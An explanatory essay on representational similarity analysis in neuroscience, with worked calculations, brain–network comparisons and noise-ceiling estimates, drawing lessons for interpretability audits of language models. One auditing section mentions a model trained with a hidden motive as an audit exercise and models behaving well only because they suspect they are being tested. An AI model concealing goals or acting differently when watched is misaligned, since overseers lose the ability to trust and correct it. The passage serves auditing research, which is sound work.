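# Lessons from representational similarity analysis in neuroscience for auditing AI systems

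## What is representational similarity analysis, and what does it share with an AI audit?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method from neuroscience for comparing two systems that respond to the same inputs. These might be a monkey's brain and a person's, or a patch of visual cortex and a layer of an artificial neural network. A researcher shows both systems the same stimuli, usually photographs, and measures how much each system's responses differ for every pair of stimuli. The researcher then checks whether the pairs that produce very different responses in one system also do so in the other. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) as a way to connect brain recordings, behaviour and computer models, which until then had no common unit of measurement.

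AI auditors examine a language model for goals or beliefs that its makers did not want. Some read the numbers the model computes internally instead of relying on what it writes. Like neuroscientists who use representational similarity analysis, these auditors infer what a system represents from a pattern of its internal activity. Neuroscientists have spent close to two decades learning how that inference can go wrong.

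### Why neurons do not match up one to one

Suppose a lab has recordings from 300 neurons in a monkey and wants to know whether a network layer with 4,000 units represents objects in the same way. The lab can't simply compare neuron 1 with unit 1, because nothing makes them counterparts. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, adds that a one-to-one mapping may not exist, and that a precise one is unlikely even between two animals of the same species. The paper compares neural codes at that scale to fingerprints, which are unique to each individual even though the fingers do the same job. Measuring instruments add to the problem, because a voxel, the small cube of tissue that functional MRI measures, pools many neurons, while an electrode may pick up just one.

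Philosophers had run into the same difficulty in the 1990s. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues describe the dispute in the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. Paul Churchland held that a brain represents a thing as a position in its state space, which has one axis per neuron, so one could compare two people's ideas of a dog by comparing positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that this works only if the two spaces are identical, and no two brains have the same neurons or the same wiring. In 2000, Laakso and Cottrell instead compared the distances between positions within each neural network. They found that networks with different input codes and different numbers of hidden units arranged the same items in much the same way.

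Churchland thought this settled the matter, but Fodor and Lepore disagreed. Two people could place dogs at the same position, "small" on one axis and "medium" on another, and still have different thoughts about dogs, because one person's axes might be size and speed while the other's are usefulness and furriness.

Laakso and Cottrell looked for what is called a second-order isomorphism, in which only the relations between representations match across two systems. For example, if cat and dog lie close together and far from truck in one system, they do so in the other as well. A first-order isomorphism would pair individual elements, such as a neuron in one system with a neuron in the other. Kriegeskorte traces the second-order approach to mathematical psychology, including work by Shepard and Chipman in 1970.

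### The three steps

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) divides the procedure into three steps. In the first, the researcher picks a brain region or a network layer and records its response to each of N stimuli. Each response is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₚ), one per channel. A channel can be a neuron, a voxel or an artificial unit. For a neuron, the number is a spike count.

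The second step produces the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table giving, for each pair of stimuli, how different the system's responses to them are. A popular measure is the correlation distance,

d(x, y) = 1 − r(x, y), with r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where the sums run over channels. It is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together, 1 for uncorrelated patterns and 2 for exact opposites. Another is the ordinary Euclidean distance,

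d(x, y) = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Correlation distance and Euclidean distance can disagree because correlation distance ignores how strongly the region responds overall. If two stimuli barely drive the region, their patterns are mostly noise. Two noise patterns have a correlation near 0, so their correlation distance is near 1, even though the region's responses don't distinguish the stimuli. Their Euclidean distance would be small. With either measure, the RDM is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so N stimuli give N(N − 1)/2 separate distances.

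The third step compares the two RDMs. Both have the stimuli as their rows and columns, whatever the number of neurons or units behind them, and so they line up entry by entry with no need to match channels. The RSA score is the correlation, or some other measure of agreement, between the two lists of distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, prefer rank correlations, since a scanner may stretch large and small distances unevenly and a model can then hope to predict only their order. Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. For m distances without ties, and with δ as the difference between a pair's two ranks, it comes to

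ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / [m(m² − 1)].

Kendall's τ_A is the number of pairs of RDM entries that both systems put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nili and colleagues recommend it when some competing models predict ties (a crude model might predict the same distance between every animal and every vehicle), because the other coefficients tend to score such a model too high relative to the true one.

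### An example by hand

This example uses invented numbers and has four stimuli and two systems: a brain region A with two recorded neurons and a network layer B with three units.

| Stimulus | Response of A | Response of B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 5 | 0, 1, 4 |
| dog | 2, 5 | 2, 1, 4 |
| car | 6, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
| truck | 8, 1 | 4, 5, 0 |

Euclidean distance is the sensible choice here, because with only two neurons the correlation distance can take no values except 0 and 2. For cat and car in A it is √(5² + 4²) = 6.40, and for the same pair in B it is √(4² + 3² + 4²), which happens to be 6.40 too. Four stimuli make six pairs:

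| Pair | Distance in A | Rank | Distance in B | Rank | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 2 | −1 |
| cat–car | 6.40 | 4 | 6.40 | 5 | −1 |
| cat–truck | 8.06 | 6 | 6.93 | 6 | 0 |
| dog–car | 5.66 | 3 | 5.39 | 3 | 0 |
| dog–truck | 7.21 | 5 | 6.00 | 4 | 1 |
| car–truck | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Kendall's τ_A is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73, and the Pearson correlation of the raw distances is 0.96. All three values come from the same two tables, so a "score of 0.9" is hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient was used.

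To check whether a score of 0.89 could arise by chance, researchers usually shuffle the stimulus labels of one system and count how often the score is at least as high. There are 24 ways to assign B's four response patterns to the four stimuli, and three of them, including the real one, score 0.89 or more. That gives p = 0.125, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Four stimuli are too few for this test. In real recordings, noise also keeps even a perfect model's score below 1, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score such a model could reach.

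One of the shuffles, which swaps cat with truck and dog with car, gives a correlation of exactly 1. A layer that responded to trucks as B responds to cats, to cars as B responds to dogs, and vice versa would match region A better than B does. This is a small example of Fodor and Lepore's complaint. An RDM records the distances between stimuli but not which property of the stimuli produced them, so two systems can score as alike while responding to different features (the mimic effect).

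### Two related measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables of pairwise relations between stimuli, with dot products in place of distances. If X and Y hold the two systems' responses, one row per stimulus and each column shifted to have mean zero, its linear form is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks, with RSA as an acknowledged inspiration. Rotating the axes or scaling all responses by one factor leaves the score alone, but stretching a single direction changes it. They wanted it that way. An index that ignores every invertible linear transformation, they proved, gives the same result for any layer with at least as many units as there are stimuli (provided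 its responses are linearly independent), and so cannot tell wide layers apart. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), a centred version of RSA is equivalent to CKA, so a warning about one usually applies to the other.

A linear encoding model predicts the response of each neuron or voxel as a weighted sum of a network's features. The researcher fits the weights on some stimuli and tests the predictions on others. This fitting requires extra data because it builds the mapping between units and neurons that RSA avoids. It also makes it easier for the network to predict the responses well, since the fit can put a large weight on a feature that accounts for very little of the network's own activity.

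### What an auditor looks for, and with what

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes auditing as investigating whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not intend. As an exercise, the company's researchers gave a version of its model Claude Haiku 3.5 a single hidden motive that drives dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. To succeed, an auditor has to name the motive, not just list the habits. In other cases, the auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

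Reading a model's program code does not help an auditor predict what the model will do. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers know the hardware and the sequence of matrix multiplications perfectly well but still cannot predict much of what a model does, because training sets billions of parameters automatically. An auditor can instead use black-box methods, which rely only on the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box methods, which also use its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. In a language model, each layer produces a long vector h of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). An interpretability-based audit uses these activations as evidence when checking a model for unwanted goals, beliefs or behaviour.

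The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that is often just a weighted sum w·h + b with a threshold. The auditor trains it on labeled activations, such as those from true and false statements, and it then returns a label or a probability for each new activation. Neuroscientists have long used the same tool, which they call a decoding model. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, note that accuracy above chance shows that some information is present but sets only a lower bound on how much, since a linear decoder misses whatever the system encodes nonlinearly. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

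With a probe the auditor must decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a network that re-expresses an activation as a few active features out of a large learned set,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where the dᵢ are directions found in training and nearly all the strengths fᵢ are zero for any one input. The output is a list of numbered features and their strengths. Somebody, a person or another model, then has to name each feature, typically by reading the texts that activate it most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) singles out this labelling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

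A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the numbered features with English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes NLAs built from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and predicts the activation as ĥ. Training reduces the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². On a scale where 0 means always predicting the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the paper's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

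This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable largely because the team first trains both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Some details in the descriptions are invented. One description, for a rhyming couplet about a carrot, quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. But the descriptions can also provide information that the model's own answers do not. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on the open model Qwen3-8B, with attributes such as the native language of people who had written essays in English.

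Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, under almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question tested in this 2026 paper.

Probes, SAEs and NLAs all read activations and leave them as they are. In an intervention, the auditor changes the activations while the model is running and watches the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of the carrot couplet, which ends in "grab it". The NLA's description at the line break suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description so that rabbit became mouse (and habit became house), ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two results. Then they added it to the real activation at that point:

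h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

with α setting the strength. With a strong enough push, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the verses came out garbled.

### The inference they share

In both fields, an investigator feeds inputs to a system, records its internal activity, and reduces that activity to a result T. T may be a correlation between RDMs for a neuroscientist, while for an auditor it may be a probe's accuracy, an active feature labeled "deception", or an English sentence about feeling tested. From T the investigator concludes C, a claim about what the system represents or how it works. How much T supports C depends on how likely T would have been if C were false, or in Bayesian terms on the ratio P(T | C) / P(T | not C). The tools produce T but not the denominator, which the investigator has to estimate by other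 means, such as using different stimuli or testing a system that certainly lacks the property.

The strength of C also matters. Pohl and colleagues distinguish four findings that can support the claim that a neural response represents a feature, and illustrate them with a person looking at apples. The response is sensitive to ripeness if one can infer ripeness from it. It is specific if ripeness explains most of its variation, and invariant if, at a given ripeness, other things such as colour make no difference to it. It is functional if the brain uses it, for example in deciding whether to eat the apple. A probe's accuracy is evidence about sensitivity. An RDM can provide evidence about sensitivity and invariance, through large distances between categories and small ones within them. Showing that a response is functional requires causal evidence, ideally from an intervention. Yet the claims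 people care about most are about function, such as that a network processes images as the cortex does, or that a model declined to blackmail someone because it recognised the scenario as a test.

An early relative of the NLA shows how much T and C can differ. Slava Chalnev built a verbaliser whose descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that ordinary linear probes classified the same activations better than Chalnev's system did, and that Chalnev took the high figure mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, without concluding that the descriptions were good.

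The auditor does have advantages over a neuroscientist. All the activations are available without measurement noise, the same input can go through the model a thousand times, and interventions need no surgery. Most audits also never compute an RDM. The methods that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues review include SAEs, projections of activations onto the model's vocabulary, and models that answer questions about activations, but no comparison of distance matrices. So the lessons of RSA concern the inference more than the formula. An auditor reading NLA descriptions doesn't need to choose between Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's, but does need to choose stimuli. Reading activations only from staged blackmail scenarios is a choice of stimulus set, just as it is when a vision lab shows its monkeys only cats and trucks.

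## What did two decades of comparing brains with models find?

Most comparisons between brains and models concern the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last of the visual areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. Neurons in the first cortical stage, V1, respond to edges at particular places in the image, and good models of them have long existed. Neurons in IT cortex respond to complex objects such as faces or chairs, and keep responding when the object moves or turns. Until 2014 no model predicted their activity well.

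### Monkeys and people

In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) used the method, in the year it appeared, to test whether inferior temporal (IT) cortex represents objects similarly in humans and monkeys. Two monkeys saw 92 photographs of isolated objects, including human and animal faces, bodies, and natural and artificial objects. Each picture appeared for about a tenth of a second while an electrode recorded one cell at a time, for a total of 674 neurons. Four people saw the same pictures in an fMRI scanner, and the team analysed the 316 IT voxels that responded most strongly to objects. Each species' RDM held the correlation distances for all 4,186 pairs of pictures. The Pearson correlation between the two RDMs was 0.49, well above what shuffled labels produced (p < 0.0001).

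In both species, animate objects separated from inanimate ones, and faces formed a tight group that included both human and animal faces. The analysis found these groups without using category labels. Simple models built on colour, outlines or edges did not reproduce them.

The two big categories did not account for the whole match, because a correlation remained within each, at 0.51 among the animate objects and 0.20 among the inanimate ones. The first figure is somewhat inflated, because faces and bodies form separate groups within the animate class. The correlation fell to 0.31 among faces alone and disappeared among the 12 human faces (−0.05), though that last figure rests on only 66 pairs of pictures.

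In human IT, pictures from opposite sides of the animate boundary were on average 36 percentile points further apart than pictures from the same side. In early visual cortex, the difference was only 5 points. Although the two regions organise the pictures quite differently, their RDMs correlated at 0.38, not far below the 0.49 between species. Kriegeskorte and colleagues attributed this to similarity of shape, which both regions reflect. Shared noise may also have contributed, because the data for both regions came from the same scans. The 0.49 correlation alone would therefore have been weak evidence for a common code between species, and the case for one rests more on which pairs of pictures the two species' RDMs agree about.

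### Deep networks and the same region

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared the same recordings with 37 model representations. Twenty-seven came from older vision models, either designed by hand or trained with few or no labels. Others were layers of a 2012 deep convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. The scores below are Kendall's τ_A. The noise ceiling for human IT was between 0.26 and 0.48. With only two monkeys, a ceiling for monkey IT could not be estimated.

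| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Deep network, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Deep network, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Animate/inanimate classifier on layer 7 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Layers and classifiers, reweighted | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Layer 7 of the deep network was the best single layer and fell just short of the ceiling. To close the gap, the researchers used 884 other images to train three linear classifiers on its features, which separated animate from inanimate objects, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. They then fitted one weight for each layer and each classifier to the human RDM, and tested the fit on pictures they had left out of it. The result reached 0.38, and they concluded that it fully explains the IT data. The same procedure did not help the older models, which dropped to 0.13, so the deep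 network must have contributed features that no reweighting of the older models' features could supply.

The classifier in the fourth row reduces each picture to a single number, roughly how animate it looks, and matches human IT as well as all of layer 7 does. When a stimulus set mixes people and animals with lifeless objects, the comparison depends heavily on that one distinction.

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used much more varied pictures and relied mainly on a linear encoding model instead of RSA. They rendered 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, varying the objects' position, size and pose and using backgrounds that gave no clue to the object. They recorded from 168 sites in monkey IT and fitted a separate regression for each site.

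They tested thousands of small networks this way. Those that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.55 among randomly drawn networks and 0.78 among networks optimised for recognition. A larger network, optimised for recognition without any neural data, predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median site, nearly double the best earlier model. They also ran the check that the animate/inanimate classifier shows is needed, comparing the network with a hypothetical observer that knew every category label perfectly. The observer predicted the neurons significantly less well, so the network's predictions reflected more than category information.

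### Layers and stages

If a network resembles the visual system as a whole, its early layers should match early stages of vision and its late layers should match late stages. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, using 15 people and 118 photographs of objects in natural settings. They used fMRI to locate brain activity and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field every millisecond, to time it. For each layer of an eight-layer network, they correlated the layer's RDM with the MEG RDM at every millisecond and noted when the correlation peaked.

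Later layers tended to peak later, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between layer number and peak time. The trend came from the last four layers, and was weakly reversed in the first four. In the fMRI data, early layers matched areas at the back of the brain and later layers matched areas further forward. The order depended on what the network had learned. It reversed in a network with random weights and was absent in one trained on the same kind of images with scrambled labels.

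Not every study has found that correspondence. In 2021, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam scanned people and tested many networks. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) calls their scanning design more powerful. For familiar objects, they found high scores only between early layers and V1, and for unfamiliar objects they found no high scores at any layer.

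### Brain-Score

By 2018 there were enough networks and recordings to rank the networks. A group including Martin Schrimpf and James DiCarlo launched Brain-Score, a public platform that scores any submitted vision network on a set of benchmarks and averages the results. The neural benchmarks mostly work like the regression used by Yamins and colleagues. The behavioural benchmarks compare a network's classifications with those of people and monkeys.

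Bowers and colleagues, who are critics of the platform, describe its state in 2022. It ranked more than 200 networks. Its benchmarks for IT came from five studies, which together used three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Across networks, scores on its two V1 benchmarks correlated at only 0.42. A version of MobileNet, a small network, scored 0.783 on one and ranked in the top ten, but scored 0.245 on the other and fell outside the top 110, a difference that averaging the two scores would hide.

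Averaging also hides differences between stimuli. One of the behavioural studies varied its images to find out what networks rely on, for example by showing the same objects as photographs and as line drawings. Brain-Score pooled those conditions into one number, so a network that handled photographs like a person could still rank well even if it handled drawings very differently.

### Nine networks with nearly the same score

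A ranking of models is useful only if the differences between them are larger than the measurement error. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks against fMRI recordings from 24 people who had looked at 62 pictures. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million parameters, and all had been trained to classify photographs.

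They scored each network before and after fitting it to the brain data. To fit a network, they reduced each layer to its 100 strongest dimensions of variation, weighted those dimensions to resemble the human RDM, and then weighted the layers. They tested the fitted networks on people and pictures not used in the fit. Trained networks accounted for about a fifth of the explainable variance before fitting and 48% after.

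Fitting also removed most of the differences between the networks. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs differed by more than the human data varied, but afterwards none did. Deeper networks scored no higher than shallow ones, and networks that recognised objects more accurately did not match the brain better. Yamins and colleagues had found in 2014 that they did, but this relation seems to level off once networks are good at the task.

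Storrs and colleagues conclude that the nine networks' shared design, a deep hierarchy of filters that each process a small part of the image, matters more than their differences. But the fit may also be flexible enough to hide real differences. The same nine networks, refitted, predicted V1 about equally well, although the pictures are arranged quite differently in V1 than in IT (one person's RDM for V1 correlated at only 0.16 with the group's RDM for IT). The expected order of layers also appeared only after fitting, with the best layers for V1 at 48% of the network's depth and those for IT at 70%. Before fitting, both were at the same depth, a little past halfway through the network.

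Suppose the conclusion C is that IT cortex works like one of these architectures in particular. The other eight would have produced almost the same result T, so P(T | C) and P(T | not C) are nearly equal and the score is very little evidence for C. It is somewhat better evidence for a broader claim about deep hierarchies of this sort. An auditor has the same problem when several explanations of a model's behaviour would produce the same reading.

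Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer an explanation for the near-ties. They checked which of hundreds of thousands of dimensions recurred across networks with different designs, tasks and training images. The recurring dimensions were also the ones that best matched human fMRI data. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them lowered its similarity to the brain only slightly. If that is right, a comparison of whole networks mostly measures the few dimensions they all learn, and the differences between networks barely affect the score.

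### The case against the benchmarks

Bowers and colleagues accept that deep networks predict brain data better than other models do, but they object to concluding that these networks are "the best models of human vision", a phrase they document in many papers. In an example they take from Guest and Martin, a digital clock perfectly predicts a mechanical clock but works on different principles. Simulations by Dujmović and colleagues suggest that a high RSA score can be misleading in the same way, since a network that classified by small planted patches of pixels matched monkey IT about as well as an ordinary network did.

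They want researchers to run controlled experiments, which change one property of the image and ask whether network and person react alike. They review many, and the networks do badly:

- Geirhos and colleagues gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People go by the shape and see a cat. A standard network answered "elephant" with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.
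- Baker and colleagues used silhouettes. Networks coped when the parts of an animal were rearranged but struggled when its outline became jagged, while people show the opposite pattern.
- In a test of fine vision, people judge whether one short line sits to the left or right of another. A square around the lines makes this harder, and a row of further squares makes it easy again, because the squares group together. Standard networks do not show the recovery.

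The network CORnet-S also classified images mainly by texture, even though its developers had called it the best current model of the primate visual pathway based on its Brain-Score.

A related dispute concerns errors. Two observers who are both usually right will agree on most images whatever their methods, so Geirhos and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

where o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance given how accurate each one is. If both are right 90% of the time, e is already 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Observed agreement of 85% sounds impressive but gives a κ of only 0.17. That happens to be the value Bowers and colleagues report between people and the ten leading networks on Brain-Score, for images with the texture removed and the edges kept. Networks trained on far more images did better on this measure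 than earlier ones, though a substantial gap remained.

### The replies

The journal printed 29 commentaries in 2023, several of them by people whose work had been criticized. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) complain that the critics dispute the leading models without producing alternatives. They consider a separate model for each phenomenon a step backwards, and want every model to take images as input and face a common set of tests. They also say that Brain-Score is adding new comparisons between models and people. Their point about method is fair, because a model that explains the squares but cannot process a photograph leaves out most of what vision has to do. A platform could also score texture and shape separately, which would answer much of the complaint about averages.

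Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, defend the networks differently, as a language in which researchers can state many hypotheses about how the brain computes. On this view, the elephant-skinned cat refutes only networks with a certain training history, and others might still behave like people. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that the models miss much of what psychologists know, and would change the stimuli and tasks to resemble what vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, go further than the critics on one point, arguing that the mismatch with human strategies is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate, but they too propose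 to repair the networks rather than abandon them.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues replied that everyone, including them, expects deep networks to play an important role. They still disagree with the other side about what a model is for and how to judge its resemblance to people, and they blame marketing for many unjustified claims.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about inference, since no reply shows that a high average score rules out reliance on texture. Their opponents make a good case about what to do next. The two positions are compatible, and a benchmark made of controlled experiments would give both sides much of what they want.

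### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Researchers have largely stopped expecting architecture to determine which models match the brain best. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that training data and training objective often matter more for the match with brains and behaviour. It also notes that nobody had established whether the dimensions models share capture concepts such as object categories or simpler properties such as edges and colours. Comparisons now include language models too, and *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a match between these models and visual cortex.

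*Representation Biases* (2026) adds a reason to distrust overall scores. Networks represent some features much more strongly than others, depending for example on how complex a feature is or how often it occurs in the training data. A distance between two responses mostly reflects the strong features. Two systems could therefore differ in a feature that both need, and the difference would barely affect their RDMs.

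Statistical methods for these comparisons have improved. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) treats both the people and the stimuli as samples, so researchers can test whether one model would still beat another with new pictures. Resampling both in the obvious way counts the measurement noise three times, which makes real differences harder to detect, and the paper's method corrects for this. It cannot correct for a confound shared by all the pictures in a set, because new samples from that set would share it too.

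The broadest attack on RSA itself came in May 2026, in a conference poster. Ramirez (2026), in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, goes after the assumption that lets researchers compare electrodes with scanners. A lab records a tiny sample of a region's neurons and hopes that distances in the sample mirror distances in the whole. The mathematical support for this hope is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It says that a random linear projection f of N points into k dimensions very probably keeps every squared distance nearly intact,

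(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²,

provided k is at least of the order of ln N / ε². Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had stated the condition openly in 2014: the measured responses should sample random dimensions of the neural space. Ramirez replies that they don't. Electrodes and voxels do not sample at random, and researchers then preprocess and normalise what they record.

Such steps can change an RDM a great deal. For example, two invented responses on three channels, (1, 2, 6) and (2, 1, 6), have a correlation distance of 0.07, so they look nearly identical. Subtracting a constant baseline of 5 from the third channel for every stimulus leaves (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1), which are negatively correlated, with a correlation distance of 1.5. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases, because subtracting the same baseline from both responses doesn't change the difference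 between them.

Ramirez reports that with real recordings, different but plausible assumptions about noise can reverse the conclusion, and that similar RSA results can support incompatible accounts of the neural code. Ramirez proposes using an explicit forward model, which specifies how a hypothesised representation, the noise and the instrument together produce the data. This demands more than current practice, though the toolbox of Schütt and colleagues already lets researchers fit the averaging that a voxel performs. The poster criticises RSA as a general principle, but it also derives conditions under which RSA comparisons are valid. Researchers still use the method. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), for example, uses classic RSA to compare networks with three regions of the human visual cortex.

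The match between monkey and human IT is probably among the safer results, because two such different instruments would be unlikely to distort the distances in the same way. But Ramirez also rejects this kind of appeal to convergent evidence, and using different instruments would not rule out a confound in the 92 pictures, since both species saw the same ones.

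## How high could the score have been?

The RDMs of monkey and human IT correlated at 0.49, and the best single network layer scored 0.24 against human IT. Noise in the recordings lowers every score, even a perfect model's, so these low numbers don't necessarily mean a poor match. Suppose a model's RDM correlates 0.4, on average, with the RDMs of individual people. If those RDMs correlate only 0.16 with each other, 0.4 is about as high as any model could get. If they correlate 0.81, a perfect model would reach 0.9, and this one explains only a fifth of the variance it could have.

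### The two bounds

The noise ceiling is the score the true model would get. Nobody has the true model, so Nili and colleagues estimate lower and upper bounds on that score from the subjects' data. For the lower bound, they correlate each subject's RDM with the mean RDM of the other subjects and average the results. For the upper bound, they do the same but include that subject in the mean.

The mean of the other subjects still contains some of their noise, so it scores a little worse than the true RDM would. The mean of everyone errs the other way, because each subject's own noise is part of it. No single RDM can beat it on these subjects. If every RDM has mean 0 and variance 1, the squared distance between two of them is proportional to one minus their correlation, and the point with the smallest average squared distance to a cloud of points is the cloud's mean. (For Spearman's coefficient,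 the researcher averages ranks instead.)

### Ten subjects

A lab scans ten people, and every pair of their RDMs correlates at r = 0.3. Write each person's distances as a list xᵢ, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that

xᵢ = s + eᵢ,

where s is the pattern that everybody shares and eᵢ is noise, unrelated to s and to anyone else's noise. Stable differences between people count as noise here, since one model RDM cannot fit them all. Two people's lists have only s in common, so the variance of s is r and the variance of the noise is 1 − r. The true RDM then scores

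r/√r = √r = √0.3 ≈ 0.55

against each person.

Averaging k people leaves s alone and divides the noise variance by k, so the mean of k lists has variance r + (1 − r)/k. One person's covariance with the mean of the other nine is r, which gives

lower bound = r / √[r + (1 − r)/(n − 1)] = 0.3/√0.378 ≈ 0.49.

When the mean includes that person, the covariance rises to r + (1 − r)/n. This is also the variance of the mean, so

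upper bound = √[r + (1 − r)/n] = √0.37 ≈ 0.61.

A model that scores 0.4 here gets 73% of the true model's score and explains 0.4²/0.3 = 53% of the explainable variance. The lab knows only the two bounds, which put the first figure somewhere between 66% and 82%. More subjects would narrow that range:

| Subjects | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound if r were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
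| 10 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The last column is a reason to be careful with the upper bound. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) points out that this bound approaches 1/√n when the data are pure noise. With four people, an upper bound of 0.5 is therefore compatible with recordings that contain no signal. The lower bound would be near zero in that case, so it is useful to look at both bounds.

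A model could agree with each person at 0.55 even though people agree with each other at only 0.3, because a comparison between two people contains both people's noise, while a comparison between a person and a model contains only one person's. Agreement between people is therefore not the ceiling on the model's score. The same thing happens outside neuroscience. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a language model fine-tuned on 2024 data predicted how survey questions would rank on a measure of ideology. Its predictions correlated 0.47 with a random half of the 2026 respondents, while the two halves correlated only 0.35 with each other.

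### Noise makes distances too large

Noise also distorts the RDM itself. Two stimuli that produce identical responses in the brain will still give different measurements, so their measured distance comes out above zero. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, derive the size of the error for squared Euclidean distances, divided by the number of channels. If a lab averages M runs, the expected distance is

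true distance + σ²/M,

where σ² is the noise variance of the difference between the two patterns. The error is always positive because the formula multiplies the noise by itself.

The remedy is to multiply differences from separate runs. Suppose there is one channel, the true difference between two stimuli is 2, and the noise in each of two runs adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. Averaging the runs and then squaring gives 9, 4, 4 or 1, with a mean of 4.5. Multiplying the difference from the first run by the difference from the second gives 9, 3, 3 or 1, with a mean of 4, the true squared distance. If the true difference is 0, the first method gives 0.5 on average, while the second gives 1 or −1 equally often and averages 0. Setting the negative estimates to zero because a real distance can't be negative would bring the bias back.

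Researchers call this a cross-validated distance. The version most common in fMRI work is the crossnobis distance, which also uses an estimate Σ of how noise varies and covaries across voxels:

d = δ₁ Σ⁻¹ δ₂ᵀ / P,

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the pattern differences from two runs and P is the number of voxels. With more than two runs, the researcher averages over all pairs of different runs. The price is a noisier estimate. With two runs and a true distance of zero, the variance doubles, and the penalty shrinks as runs accumulate.

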